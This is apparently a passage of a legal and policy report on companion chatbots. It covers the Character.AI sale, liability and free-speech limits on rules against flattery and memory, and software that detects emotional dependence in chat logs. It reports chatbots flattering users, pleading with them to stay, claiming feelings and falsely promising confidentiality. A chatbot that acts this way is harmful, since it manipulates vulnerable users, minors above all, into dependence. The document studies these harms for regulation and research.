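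On 2 December, the company announced the winners of an auction (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition would take over the platform for more than $32 million, and Disney would pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. The two bids total less than the eight months of computing costs. The court has scheduled a hearing on the sales for 7 and 8 December.

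According to the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company is seeking to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. This generally means that the buyer gets the app without the seller's debts, and people with claims against the old company share whatever money remains. Bankruptcy also pauses most private suits against a company, though not usually a state's enforcement of its laws. The documents that Bot Mutiny reviewed did not address what would happen to the lawsuits. A parent who sued now might prove a serious defect and still recover very little, unless a richer defendant such as Google was also found liable.

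The sale could also transfer what users confided to chatbots. In a test by two consumer groups, a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist promised that anything the user shared "stays just between you and me". Attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia have intervened in the case, and in November the states asked the judge to exclude sensitive data and any models trained on it from the sale. The company says that no accounts or associated data of users under 18 will pass to Smirks and Pangs. But Jones objects that deleting a child's conversations does not remove what a model has already learned from them.

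### Dana's claim

Suppose Dana lives in California and sues the operator after her eight weeks. She would need to establish the following:

| Question | Her best answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| What was the injury? | She lost her friends and several hours a day | No diagnosis, physical injury or expense |
| Which feature was defective? | Sycophancy, strengthened by memory | The operator will call it expression |
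| What was the safer design? | A less flattering version of the same assistant | Many users prefer the flattery |
| What did the operator fail to warn about? | That heavy use might draw a teenager away from her friends | The research on teenagers is thin |
| Did the feature cause the injury? | Her use rose as the assistant grew warmer | The quarrel could explain everything |

Her case probably fails on the first question. American courts are reluctant to award damages for emotional harm alone, and a person normally cannot sue a manufacturer for losing touch with friends. Her case would be stronger if a doctor diagnosed depression in week 10 and treatment cost $6,000, but product liability would then help her only because she had become ill.

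If she does fall ill, her lawyer has to choose which feature to attack. "Already leaving?" has an obvious alternative, a polite goodbye, and Flourish shows that a companion app can use one. But it is hard to blame a depression on one question. The memory function is clearly part of the product's design, but the evidence of social harm is stronger for sycophancy, which engineers can probably reduce while keeping memory.

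The operator would reply that people like the warmer version, which counts as a benefit under the risk-utility test. Dana could answer that the people Ibrahim and colleagues studied preferred flattery but did not think the advice that came with it was better.

She could lose on causation even if she won on everything else. Suppose that in the invented trial from the discussion of the EU bans, with 100,000 teenagers in each group, the 300 cases with the warm version and the 200 with the plain one were depressions. If each depression costs $50,000 in treatment and suffering, the 100 extra cases cost $5 million, or $50 per user. If the plain version would cost only $10 per user in lost subscriptions and enjoyment, the warm design easily fails the risk-utility test.

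Yet no individual could prove her case from these figures. If the warm version never prevented a depression, the probability that it caused any particular one is

(R − 1) ÷ R

where R is the risk with the warm version divided by the risk with the plain one. Here R is 1.5, which gives the same one in three as before. A court that wants causation to be more likely than not needs an R above 2, meaning more than 400 cases against 200. So a jury could agree that the assistant was defective and that it had made about 100 teenagers ill, and all 300 could still lose. Dana would need something about her own case to improve the odds, such as messages showing that she was ready to make up with her friends until the assistant talked her out of it.

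A warning claim avoids some of these problems, because a warning doesn't change the chatbot's replies. In Florida, the claim fails if the parent would not have read the warning or already knew the danger. Dana's parents could testify, as Garcia alleged, that they would have stepped in had they known. A jury might believe them, because the rise in their daughter's use from 20 minutes to 3 hours was a specific sign to look for.

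Even then, few lawyers would take a $6,000 case that needs expert witnesses and a search of a technology company's records. Most of the families who have sued so far suffered far worse harm, including the death of a child.

### The revised EU Product Liability Directive

A claimant in Europe will soon have some advantages that Dana lacks in California. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive, under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product. The new directive expressly includes software, whether it comes on a device or through the cloud. Liability is strict, so the claimant must prove damage, a defect and a causal link, but not carelessness.

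A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This standard resembles the consumer-expectation test and does not require the claimant to propose a safer design. The court must consider foreseeable use, the needs of the product's intended users, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. A company that controls updates can also be liable for defects that arise later, which suits chatbots because their behavior can change overnight.

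The directive covers damage to psychological health only if it is medically recognized. Its recitals refer to harm that affects a person's general state of health and could require therapy or treatment. Depression can qualify, but loneliness and the loss of friends do not. Dana's claim would therefore fail in Europe too for lack of a recognized injury, unless she became ill.

The largest difference between EU and US law is in how claimants prove their case. In the EU, if a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of injury the claimant suffered, so a finding that a chatbot had breached the AI Act's ban on manipulation could help a private claimant too. Where technical complexity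 makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the company must then rebut it. American claimants can also demand internal documents before trial, but they don't get these presumptions.

These presumptions might not help a claimant whose own evidence puts the probability of the link at one in three, because she must still show that the link is likely. The directive also leaves open the question that troubled the Florida court. Its recitals exclude information, such as the content of media files and e-books, from the definition of a product. A chatbot's reply is more like software in operation than the content of a stored file, but operators will probably argue otherwise, and the EU's Court of Justice will eventually have to decide.

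## Whether free-speech law allows rules on how a chatbot relates to its users

Character.AI's main defence in the Garcia case was that the First Amendment, the US Constitution's guarantee of free speech, barred every claim. An operator could raise the same defence against New York's Article 48 or California's SB 1119. A chatbot relates to its users almost entirely through words, so a rule about the relationship easily becomes a rule about what the chatbot may write.

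### Content, viewpoint and conduct

American courts first ask why a law restricts speech. A law that restricts speech because of its subject or message is content-based and normally faces strict scrutiny. The government must then prove that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest, and few laws pass that test. Courts are even harsher on viewpoint discrimination, in which a law permits one opinion on a subject and forbids the opposing one. The government can much more easily defend a law that regulates conduct, or that restricts speech for reasons unrelated to the message.

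The closest precedent for chatbots is *Chiles v. Salazar*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided on 31 March 2026. Colorado had forbidden licensed counsellors to try to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who uses only talk therapy, sued. Colorado argued that it was regulating a treatment and that any effect on speech was incidental.

The justices disagreed, eight to one, because Chiles only speaks with her clients. They also found that Colorado had taken a side, since its law let counsellors help a gay client accept his orientation but not help him try to change it. They sent the case back to the lower courts, which had not reviewed the law strictly enough.

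Justice Neil Gorsuch's opinion describes two ways a law can restrict speech without facing strict scrutiny. The speech may be closely connected to a separate illegal act, as an offer to sell contraband is. Or the reason for the law may be unrelated to the message. For example, a ban on outdoor fires can apply to a protester who burns a flag, because the fire is dangerous whatever the protester means by it.

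A rule against telling a user "I missed you" would differ from the fire ban because an inspector has to read the message to know whether the operator broke the rule. A rule that closed every chat at midnight would resemble the fire ban.

### Why American legislators write about features

China's 2023 Measures require chatbots to uphold the Core Socialist Values. An American court would almost certainly strike down an equivalent rule as viewpoint discrimination. Even a politically neutral list of banned content would be hard to defend unless it kept to a few traditional categories, such as fraud, defamation and obscenity. An American legislator who wants to stop flattery or emotional pressure therefore has a reason to write the rule around a design feature instead of content.

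China's constitution also includes a right to free speech, but Chinese courts cannot strike down a law for violating it. The drafters of the 2026 Measures could therefore add emotional dependence to a list of forbidden content without planning for a court challenge.

The American preference for feature rules comes partly from the First Amendment. Such rules also suit relationship harms better, and the suits against social media companies had already focused on features.

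However, New York might not avoid First Amendment limits by calling a chatbot's flattery a feature. Gorsuch rejected Colorado's attempt to call talk a treatment, writing that "The First Amendment is no word game." Eric Goldman's blog calls the line between an app's defects and its expression "illusory" and argues that the First Amendment should also cover a developer's design choices.

### What Judge Conway decided about speech

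In Garcia, Judge Anne Conway first allowed Character.AI to base its speech defence on its users' right to receive speech. People normally cannot assert someone else's rights in court, but judges make exceptions for sellers whose customers would lose access to something. Conway compared the company to a beer vendor who had asserted young men's rights when challenging a law that stopped them from buying beer.

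She then found that the company had not shown there was any speech for users to receive. It had compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects, but she thought it had not explained how the two were alike.

Conway relied instead on a separate opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about how social media companies moderate posts. Barrett asked whether a human has made an expressive choice when a company leaves the decision to a language model. Conway thought Character.AI's output was closer to that situation, and said she was "not prepared" to hold that it was speech "at this stage".

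The company could have tried again with more evidence, but the case settled first, and no appeal court ruled on the question. FIRE, a free-speech organization, had asked Conway to allow an immediate appeal in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), because early rulings on a new technology can shape the law for decades.

Clay Calvert, a First Amendment scholar, argues in AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) that Conway used the wrong precedent. Barrett was writing about companies that select or remove other people's posts, but Character.AI's software produces new words. Calvert also finds it odd that Conway based the defence on users' rights and then looked for an editorial choice by the company. Both criticisms seem right.

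His point about interactivity is weaker. He quotes the Supreme Court's remark that readers of choose-your-own-adventure books have decided the plot since 1969. But those books are fully written before anyone opens them, and readers who make the same choices get the same story.

### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

One argument for protection is that speech is whatever communicates ideas, and users understand a chatbot's replies as ideas, so the replies are speech. Calvert's argument is largely of this kind. The Supreme Court protected video games because they communicate ideas through devices such as characters and dialogue, and a companion chatbot has both. The first premise is doubtful, because people can find a message where nobody put one, for example in a horoscope that a program assembled at random. A reader's understanding may therefore not be enough to make something speech.

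FIRE puts more weight on developers. They make expressive choices when they train and instruct a model, the model's output reflects those choices, and users add their own expression through their prompts. This argument works well for a character that a writer deliberately made jealous, but less well for flattery that a model learned from users' ratings, because nobody chose the flattery. An operator that claimed the flattery as its own expression would also be admitting that it intended the chatbot to flatter people, which could help someone suing over the design.

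Character.AI relied mainly on the rights of listeners. It argued that people have a right to receive speech whatever its source, and that a court that restricts a chatbot takes some of that speech away from them. EFF, a digital rights group, and the Center for Democracy and Technology also defended this right in a joint brief in Garcia. They warned that without any protection for chatbot output, the government could ban chatbots that criticize the administration.

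The listener argument avoids the problem of finding a speaker, but Conway still required proof that the output was speech. Goldman thinks it plainly was, yet is uncomfortable celebrating a right to receive speech when the listener was allegedly addicted to it and used it for self-harm.

Garcia's lawyers argued that speech must express someone's intention to convey a message. They said a language model has no intentions, so its output is not speech unless the company can show that a person meant it. They cited a 1980s case about Blackie the Talking Cat, whose owners objected to paying for a business licence (Bomboy, 2025, *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*). An appeal court refused to consider the cat's free-speech rights because he was not a person. TLPC, a University of Colorado law clinic, added that copyright law does not protect works without a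 human author either.

The company answered that the cat case was a humorous footnote in which the court did not consider listeners. It also argued that courts ask about intent only when someone expresses a message through conduct, such as burning a flag. Conway agreed that the test came from cases about conduct, but concluded that words must be expressive too.

The argument from intent would remove protection from too much. A chatbot's summary of a senator's voting record has no more intention behind it than "I missed you", yet a law against such summaries would be obvious censorship. Higher courts will therefore probably give chatbot output at least some protection. Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025) reports that Garcia's lawyers argued, as a fallback, that even if the output was speech, the First Amendment did not protect the kind that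 led a teenager to suicide.

### Violent games and addictive feeds

In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The Court said California could not create a new category of forbidden speech for children. It also found that the state's studies showed a correlation between games and aggression but did not prove that the games caused it. New York would have somewhat better evidence against flattery, because researchers have run randomized experiments on sycophantic chatbots. But the main trials studied adults, while Article 48 protects minors.

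Describing speech as addictive does not necessarily remove its protection. Goldman points to *Angelilli v. Activision*, in which an Illinois court rejected claims that the game platform Roblox had addicted its users. The court reasoned that the features that make a game engaging also help make its expression effective.

Courts have been more sympathetic to rules on social media feeds. California restricts feeds that use a minor's personal data to choose what to show. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Snap, argued that the law interfered with companies' editorial judgment, according to EPIC, a privacy group that defended the law. But the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that NetChoice had not shown that the feeds were protected expression, Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Sue California Over Social Media Access Law* reports. Meta and TikTok have since brought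 their own challenges.

New York's SAFE for Kids Act, a similar law, lets parents decide whether platforms may show children personalized feeds and send them overnight alerts. The rules are due to take effect on 25 January 2027, and in November NetChoice asked a federal judge to block them (*NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules* (2026)).

These cases help chatbot regulators less than they might seem to, because a ban on flattery, unlike a feed law, restricts wording. The Ninth Circuit also ruled only on what NetChoice had proved about feeds, so another company with better evidence could get a different result.

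### Age checks

Article 48 raises a separate problem for adults, who must pass an age check before an operator may offer them the features the article bans for minors. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check ages. The Court did not apply strict scrutiny, because states may keep such material from minors and the check burdens adults only incidentally.

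New York could argue that its age check burdens adults no more than the Texas one does. An operator would answer that minors, who have no right to pornography, do have a right to ordinary conversation, including with a warm or opinionated chatbot. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* (2026), a memo from a New York business group, says the age checks in an earlier version of the bill raise serious constitutional concerns.

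Lower courts disagree about how far states may limit minors' access to online material other than pornography. In June, the Sixth Circuit sided with Ohio over its law restricting minors' use of social media, a ruling that Masnick and Gellis (2026) criticize in *netchoice*, a collection of posts on the news site Techdirt. But NetChoice (2026), in a complaint against Nebraska, cites a February ruling from Virginia as one of many that rejected limits on minors' access.

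### A ban on flattery

Of the rules considered here, a ban on flattery looks most like regulation of content, because an inspector can apply it only by reading what the chatbot wrote. It may even discriminate by viewpoint, since it could bar a chatbot from calling a user's essay brilliant but not from calling it dull.

New York's best answer comes from Justice Elena Kagan's separate opinion in Chiles. Kagan agreed that Colorado had discriminated by viewpoint, but she noted that courts have sometimes reviewed a content-based law less strictly when it is viewpoint-neutral and there is no realistic possibility that the government is suppressing ideas. A ban on chatbots telling teenagers that their essays are brilliant doesn't protect any official opinion. However, Kagan was writing about health care, and only Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined her opinion.

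Her reasoning also applies better to praise than to excessive agreement. If a 17-year-old says immigration should be lower and the chatbot agrees, the attorney general would have to decide whether it agreed too much. That would give a government official power over political conversation, which the First Amendment is meant to prevent.

Legislators could reduce this risk by limiting the ban to praise of the user, or to flattery that endangers the user. In a June letter opposing Article 48, the trade association CCIA (2026) quotes wording about flattery that a chatbot prioritizes "over the user's safety". CCIA considers even this wording too vague and warns of a chilling effect, in which companies would avoid lawful speech because they could not tell what was prohibited.

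A legislature could also regulate training, for instance by forbidding operators to reward a model for replies that minors rate highly. The rule would apply whatever kind of reply minors liked, so it looks more like regulation of conduct than of speech. It still might not survive a free-speech challenge, because FIRE cites several appeals courts that protect the process of creating speech as well as the result.

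### A limit on reusing what a user disclosed

A rule on memory can look like an ordinary privacy law. It restricts what an operator does with information, and it applies whether the chatbot brings up Dana's quarrel to comfort her, flatter her or teach her to write dialogue.

Article 48 makes this defence harder because its memory rule covers only health information and personal matters. To apply it, an inspector has to check the subject of what the chatbot recalled, such as whether it was a quarrel or an algebra mistake. California's SB 1119 depends less on subject matter because it turns off memory between conversations by default, with exceptions. Legislators who target only the most sensitive memories restrict less speech, but their rule looks more like regulation of content.

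Operators would also cite *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that barred drug companies from using records of doctors' prescriptions for marketing without the doctors' consent. FIRE quotes the Court's statement that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech". New York could reply that Vermont singled out marketers and let others use the same records, whereas Article 48 applies equally to all the operators it covers. A memory rule is therefore more likely to survive than a flattery ban, though its survival is far from certain.

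### A time reminder

A reminder restricts nothing that the chatbot writes, and the clock triggers it whatever the conversation is about. But it makes the operator deliver a message chosen by the government, and courts treat this as a restriction on speech too. The main exception is for plain, uncontroversial facts in commercial speech, so a reminder's wording matters more than its timing:

| Required message | Likely treatment |
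|---|---|
| You are talking to an AI | A plain fact about the product, so probably lawful |
| You have been chatting for two hours | Also a plain fact |
| Consider taking a break | Mild advice, so less certain |
| This product may harm your mental health | A disputed claim, and the most likely to fail |

Courts are already considering whether states can require warning labels on social media. A federal court blocked Colorado's labels for minors in 2025. The state's appeal was pending when NetChoice (2026) cited that decision, together with Chiles, against similar labels in Minnesota. NetChoice sued New York over its warning labels on 13 November (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*). It is also challenging California's, according to Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*.

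New York's 2025 notice that an AI companion is not human is much easier to defend than these warnings. The notice describes the operator's own product, which helps answer a possible objection that a private conversation is not commercial speech. Few companies would want to argue in court that the notice is controversial.

A hard time limit is legally riskier than a reminder. The two-hour daily limit in SB 1119 applies regardless of what the chatbot says, which helps California defend it, but it also cuts off lawful conversation altogether. Industry groups have challenged even milder time-based rules. NetChoice, for example, has asked a court to block an Arkansas law that bans social media notifications during set hours.

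### Why proof of harm makes a law easier to defend

Colorado also compared its law to malpractice suits, in which patients can win damages for what a professional told them. The Supreme Court rejected the comparison because Colorado could punish a counsellor without proving any injury. A patient who sues for malpractice must prove that the professional's breach of duty caused an injury, and this demanding requirement protects speech that harms nobody.

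A lawsuit like Garcia's differs from Article 48 in the same way. New York's law doesn't require proof that a chatbot's words hurt anyone, which makes it easy to enforce but more exposed to a constitutional challenge. A ban modelled on the EU's rule against manipulation would be easier to defend in an American court, but violations would be much harder to prove.

Proof of injury may not be enough either. Character.AI argued, in a motion discussed in AEI's *Free speech or culpable conduct when role playing chatbots allegedly harm minors*, that courts had consistently dismissed negligence and product liability claims over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led minors to suicide. Calvert thinks a great many precedents support the company.

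Rules against deception have a further advantage because fraud is one of the traditional exceptions to free-speech protection. Such a rule is well suited to a chatbot that tells a child it is a human doctor. It is less suited to one that says "I missed you," because the Supreme Court has refused to treat all false statements as unprotected, and a user may understand those words as part of a fiction.

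### Legal challenges by December 2026

As of early December 2026, no constitutional challenge to a companion-chatbot law appears to have been reported. The closest case is a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's 2024 AI law, which mainly concerns discrimination. NetChoice welcomed the suit and said that the law's vague requirements chill protected speech. A ruling could show how courts treat a developer's choices about its model, but the court could decide the case without considering emotional relationships.

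Article 48 is more likely to be challenged in court than the earlier companion laws, because it restricts far more of what a chatbot may say. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, and technology groups often sue shortly before a law takes effect. NetChoice, for example, challenged New York's feed rules about two months before their start date. If a judge blocked Article 48 while a case continued, New York's 2025 law would still require notices and crisis referrals.

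### Proportionality in Europe

European law also protects free expression, including the right to receive information, under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights and Article 11 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. Courts ask whether a restriction has a clear legal basis, serves a legitimate aim such as protecting health or the rights of others, and goes no further than necessary. In reviewing the memory rule in the proposed EU KIDS Act, a court could consider how vulnerable minors are, whether the safety exception is wide enough, and whether parental controls would work as well. Because European courts do not put a law at a severe disadvantage just for regulating content, a ban on flattering minors might survive in Europe and fail in the United States on the same evidence. Vague wording could still be a problem in Europe, because operators must be able to foresee what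 the law forbids.

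## Proving a harmful relationship from conversation records

A law that requires proof of harm is easier to defend in an American court, but someone has to supply that proof. An official enforcing China's ban on inducing dependence, an EU authority investigating manipulation and a parent suing for damages would probably all start with the operator's conversation records. Software can find many signs in these records that a user relies heavily on a chatbot. But it has so far missed the two signs closest to dependence, and the text alone seldom shows whether the chatbot made the user worse off.

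### From single messages to a relationship

The result depends heavily on whether the unit of measurement is one message, one session or a history of months. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied adults' conversations on Character.AI and Replika. They found at least one sign of overreliance in 63.2% of the transcripts but in only 9.8% of the users' messages. They found evidence of harm in 10.5% of the transcripts.

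Researchers also have to decide whose words to examine. The chatbot's replies show how the product behaves, and the user's messages show how the user responds. The researchers then define each sign narrowly enough for different readers to apply it the same way, and have several people label a sample. Finally, they compare the software's labels with the human ones. They can't tell whether the software has detected compulsive use unless people agree on what it looks like in a conversation.

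### What the overreliance study measured

The conversations came from an earlier survey of 303 adult users, 167 of whom agreed to donate their chats. Nguyen and colleagues excluded people who had sent only screenshots, along with transcripts that were entirely role-play. That left 114 transcripts from 110 people.

The researchers drew 14 signs of overreliance from 44 earlier papers and 35 kinds of relational harm from another 69. Three to five people independently labelled each transcript, and only labels supported by a majority were kept. Agreement was fairly good, with a median Krippendorff's alpha of 0.73 for the signs and 0.78 for the harms, where 1 is perfect agreement.

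The table shows eight of the signs. The last column gives the best score any detector achieved, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What the user does | Times found | Transcripts | Best detector score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares details of private life | 608 | 35 | 0.85 |
| Treats the chatbot as a genuine companion | 457 | 58 | 0.70 |
| Trusts its personal advice | 201 | 22 | 0.91 |
| Depends on it for comfort | 178 | 16 | 0.78 |
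| Defers to its judgment on emotional matters | 87 | 13 | 0.93 |
| Treats it as the only one who can meet a need | 16 | 5 | 0.96 |
| Sees no need to talk to other people | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Returns compulsively | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The most common signs are the least alarming. One person showed the second sign by asking a chatbot about its "life as a spy". Five transcripts contained 60.7% of the messages that showed any sign, so heavy reliance was concentrated in a few people.

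The 12 transcripts with evidence of harm show different kinds of harm. One woman felt guilty for not spending more time with her companion, which is clearly a relationship harm. A man who told Replika that his wife had cheated on him was hurt when it responded by asking his name, but that harm came from a single clumsy reply. The study also counts dependency as both a sign and a harm, and it makes up 19 of the 117 harms, so some of the overlap between overreliance and harm follows from the definitions.

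The study also provides little evidence about slow change, because only 63 people's files had usable dates, and half of those covered about two and a half hours or less.

### What the detectors found and missed

Nguyen and colleagues tested three open models (Gemma 4, Kimi 2.6 and GLM 4.7) on their own computers, so that no conversation went to an outside company. For each message, a model read up to five messages before it and five after it, and decided whether a particular sign was present.

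Two measures describe how well a detector works. Precision is the share of its flags that are right, and recall is the share of real cases that it finds. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The researchers considered a detector satisfactory if its F1 was at least 0.70 and its average score across messages with and without the sign was at least 0.80. Twelve of the 14 signs had at least one satisfactory detector. This result somewhat overstates how well the detectors work, because the researchers tried many combinations of models and prompts on the same data and reported the best one for each sign.

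The test sets also contained one real case for every four other messages, whereas most signs are far rarer in practice. A detector with 90% precision and 90% recall on such a test wrongly flags 2.5% of the other messages. Of the 12,726 user messages in the study, 178 showed dependence for comfort. The detector would find about 160 of these and wrongly flag about 314 others, so only about a third of its flags would be right. It might do better in practice, since the researchers deliberately made half of the other messages in the test sets confusing. They warn that their precision figures do not carry over to ordinary use.

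No detector found any cases of the two signs closest to the usual meaning of emotional dependence, giving up other people and being unable to stay away (compulsive return). There were only six examples of the two signs combined, so this doesn't prove that software could never find them. But the human labellers also agreed least about compulsive return (an alpha of 0.53). Nguyen and colleagues suggest that usage patterns over time and users' own reports may capture such behaviour better than conversations do.

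### Detectors that look for harmful replies

*CompanionHarm*, a benchmark that Renwen Zhang and four colleagues released in August 2026, tests whether software can recognize harm in real multi-turn conversations. According to *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026), these conversations are exchanges with Replika that users posted on Reddit, and the benchmark's categories cover 13 kinds of harmful chatbot behaviour, including sexual content and encouragement of self-harm as well as manipulation, control, infidelity and disregard for the user.

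The categories come from *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024), for which an overlapping team collected 110,258 Reddit posts and 40,243 images, mostly screenshots of chats. People tend to post screenshots because something in them is striking, so the collection will contain few of the ordinary conversations that make up most of a relationship. All 13 categories describe what the chatbot does, so even a perfect detector could prove that a companion was manipulative but not that its user had become dependent. Dependence is also missing from the options in *AICompanionBench* (2026), a similar collection of 2,123 Replika excerpts for which the model must choose one of eight harms or "No Harm".

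Ordinary moderation software does badly on these behaviours. In tests by Liao and colleagues, a general-purpose safety model from OpenAI scored about 37 out of 100 at identifying the category of harm, while a model they trained on failed companion conversations scored 68.

Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, take a similar approach at Microsoft. Their software analyses only the chatbot's replies and looks for eight behaviours, such as claiming emotions, presenting itself as better than human company, and asking the user to stay for the chatbot's sake. A classifier that needs little compute picks out suspicious replies, and a language model checks them. On replies that a person had labelled, the system had a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.76.

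The software was weakest on claims of emotion, where no version scored above 0.58. New York's Article 48 forbids such claims to minors, so an operator that relied on the software to comply would miss violations and block permitted replies. Role-play also caused problems. When a language model alone judged the Replika excerpts, it flagged 26.7% of replies for claiming a physical body, and most of those contained stage directions.

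The flagged replies clustered. In conversations that showed signs of delusion, a plea for the user's attention was 7.3 times as likely right after another such plea as it was overall. Part of this may reflect that some conversations have many pleas and others have none. Still, a run of flagged replies is better evidence of a pattern than a single reply. Akpinar and colleagues stress that such a run is not evidence that any particular user came to harm.

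Applied to Dana's eight weeks, the two approaches would find roughly this:

| Week | Signs in Dana's messages | Signs in the assistant's replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1: homework | None | None |
| 3: the quarrel | Shares private life | None, as recalling a quarrel is not on the list |
| 5: it missed her and understands her better than her friends do | Perhaps treats it as a companion | Claims emotions; presents itself as better than people |
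| 6: "already leaving?" | None | Perhaps asks her to stay for its own sake |
| 8: no friends | Sees no need for other people, if she writes so | None |

The best evidence for an investigator comes from the assistant in week 5, and it would help to prove a breach of a feature rule. To prove a breach of a rule about effects, the investigator needs evidence from week 8, but the detectors never found the relevant sign, and Dana may never put it into words.

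### What developers have published

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is roughly 1.2 million people. OpenAI also reported that an updated GPT-5 gave acceptable answers in 97% of difficult test conversations about emotional reliance, up from 50% before the update. In August 2025, it had reported that sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to under 6% with GPT-5, on prompts designed to provoke them.

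OpenAI's 0.15% and the 63.2% that Nguyen and colleagues found are hardly comparable. OpenAI's figure counts worrying attachment among all users of a general-purpose assistant, while the other counts any of 14 signs, including ordinary confiding, among users of companion apps. A regulator could get almost any number between them by changing the definition. A weekly figure also doesn't show whether the same people appear every week, which matters more for dependence than the total.

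The test scores for GPT-5 measure replies, so they can't show whether users became less reliant. Outsiders also could not check the scores against the conversations. Microsoft's newer work discloses more about its definitions and errors, but Akpinar and colleagues applied it to research collections, not to traffic from Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot. In the most ordinary of these collections, their system flagged 1.5% of replies.

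Dalia Hashad of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, said at an October 2026 conference on psychological harm that "not even the companies building it understand the psychological damage" (SmarterArticles, *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly*, 2026). The published measures provide little evidence against this, since they cover what people and chatbots write rather than what happens to the people afterwards.

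### One million users and 54,250 alerts

Suppose an operator has 1 million users, of whom 0.5% are dependent. Its detector flags 90% of dependent users (its sensitivity) and does not flag 95% of the others (its specificity). These numbers are invented, and the accuracy figures are generous for a detector that has to assess a whole person.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
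| Not dependent | 49,750 | 945,250 | 995,000 |

If p is the share of users who are dependent, the share of alerts that are right is

(p × sensitivity) ÷ (p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity))

Here, 4,500 of the 54,250 alerts are right, or 8.3%, so about 11 in 12 are wrong, much as with the hypothetical detector of suicidal thoughts. The detector's error rate is low, but people who are not dependent outnumber those who are by 199 to 1, so most alerts are false. For half of the alerts to be right, its specificity would have to be about 99.55%.

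A law that required operators to act on every alert would therefore mostly affect people who didn't need help. This may be acceptable if the response is mild. Nguyen and colleagues suggest, for example, that when a user keeps deferring to a chatbot, it could ask what she thinks before giving its own opinion. That would delay a wrongly flagged user by a few seconds, but telling her parents or cutting off a companion she values could do real damage. Nguyen and colleagues argue that more intrusive responses should require stronger evidence, and that an automated alert alone should never justify a drastic one.

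The operator could have staff check the alerts first. At 15 minutes each, this would take about 13,600 hours, or a year's work for eight people. A large company could afford that, but its staff would read the private conversations of 49,750 people who were not dependent.

The same detector is more useful in a lawsuit, because people who sue over dependence are more likely to be dependent than other users. If half of them were, about 95% of the alerts in their cases would be correct. An alert still wouldn't show that the chatbot caused the dependence.

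Comparing groups doesn't remove the problem. In the invented trial from the discussion of the EU bans, 300 of 100,000 teenagers with a warm assistant stopped seeing their friends, against 200 of 100,000 with a plain one. This detector would flag about 5,255 teenagers in the first group and 5,170 in the second. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about four times in ten. If the teenagers honestly told researchers whether they still saw their friends, the gap of 100 would be far too large to attribute to chance.

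### Reading intimate conversations over time

To notice a change over eight weeks, an operator has to keep eight weeks of conversations, or scores derived from them, and link them to one person. But the GDPR requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. A note that a named user is probably dependent may also count as sensitive health data.

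That note records the operator's inference, perhaps drawn from what the user told the chatbot about a quarrel, a bad night and a cancelled dinner. Chesterman (2026), in *AI companions are coming. Privacy rules are not ready*, points out that traditional privacy rules concern the collection of data, and argues that chatbots need rules on inference. A strict rule would protect users from advertisers who want to know who is lonely, but without an exception for safety, it would also forbid inferring that a user is dependent on the chatbot.

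Limits on memory create a similar conflict. New York's Article 48 may allow a separate program to monitor a minor's older conversations. But if the chatbot then told Dana that she had not mentioned her friends in a month, it would be using personal matters from earlier sessions, which the article forbids.

Operators could also misuse the information they get from monitoring. Nguyen and colleagues warn that companies might keep the results as profiles or use them to increase engagement. Monitoring can also show an operator which users can't bring themselves to leave, and those users are the most likely to pay for a subscription.

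Akpinar and colleagues reduce the intrusion by ignoring what users write, though a chatbot reply such as "I'm sorry your husband left" still reveals a good deal about the user. They recommend encrypting the results, deleting them when they are no longer needed, and testing the software on other data so that staff don't routinely read customers' chats. They also advise against using the results to judge specific users, which a duty to intervene would require the operator to do.

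Asking for consent would respect users' privacy, but it would leave gaps. In the survey that Nguyen and colleagues drew on, only 55% of people agreed to donate their chats, and those who refused may have had the most to hide. Conversations also contain secrets about partners and relatives who were not asked for consent.

### Evidence that does not require monitoring every user

Regulators and courts have other sources of evidence, each of which answers a different question:

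| Source | What it could show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | That a product applies pressure or claims feelings under known conditions | How often real users experience this, and what it does to them |
| Audits of design and training goals | What the operator tried to achieve and what it knew | Whether anyone came to harm |
| Aggregate usage data | How many people use the product for hours, and whether a design change increased that | Whether they are dependent or just enjoy it |
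| Access for researchers | Whether a design makes dependence more common | What caused one person's problems |

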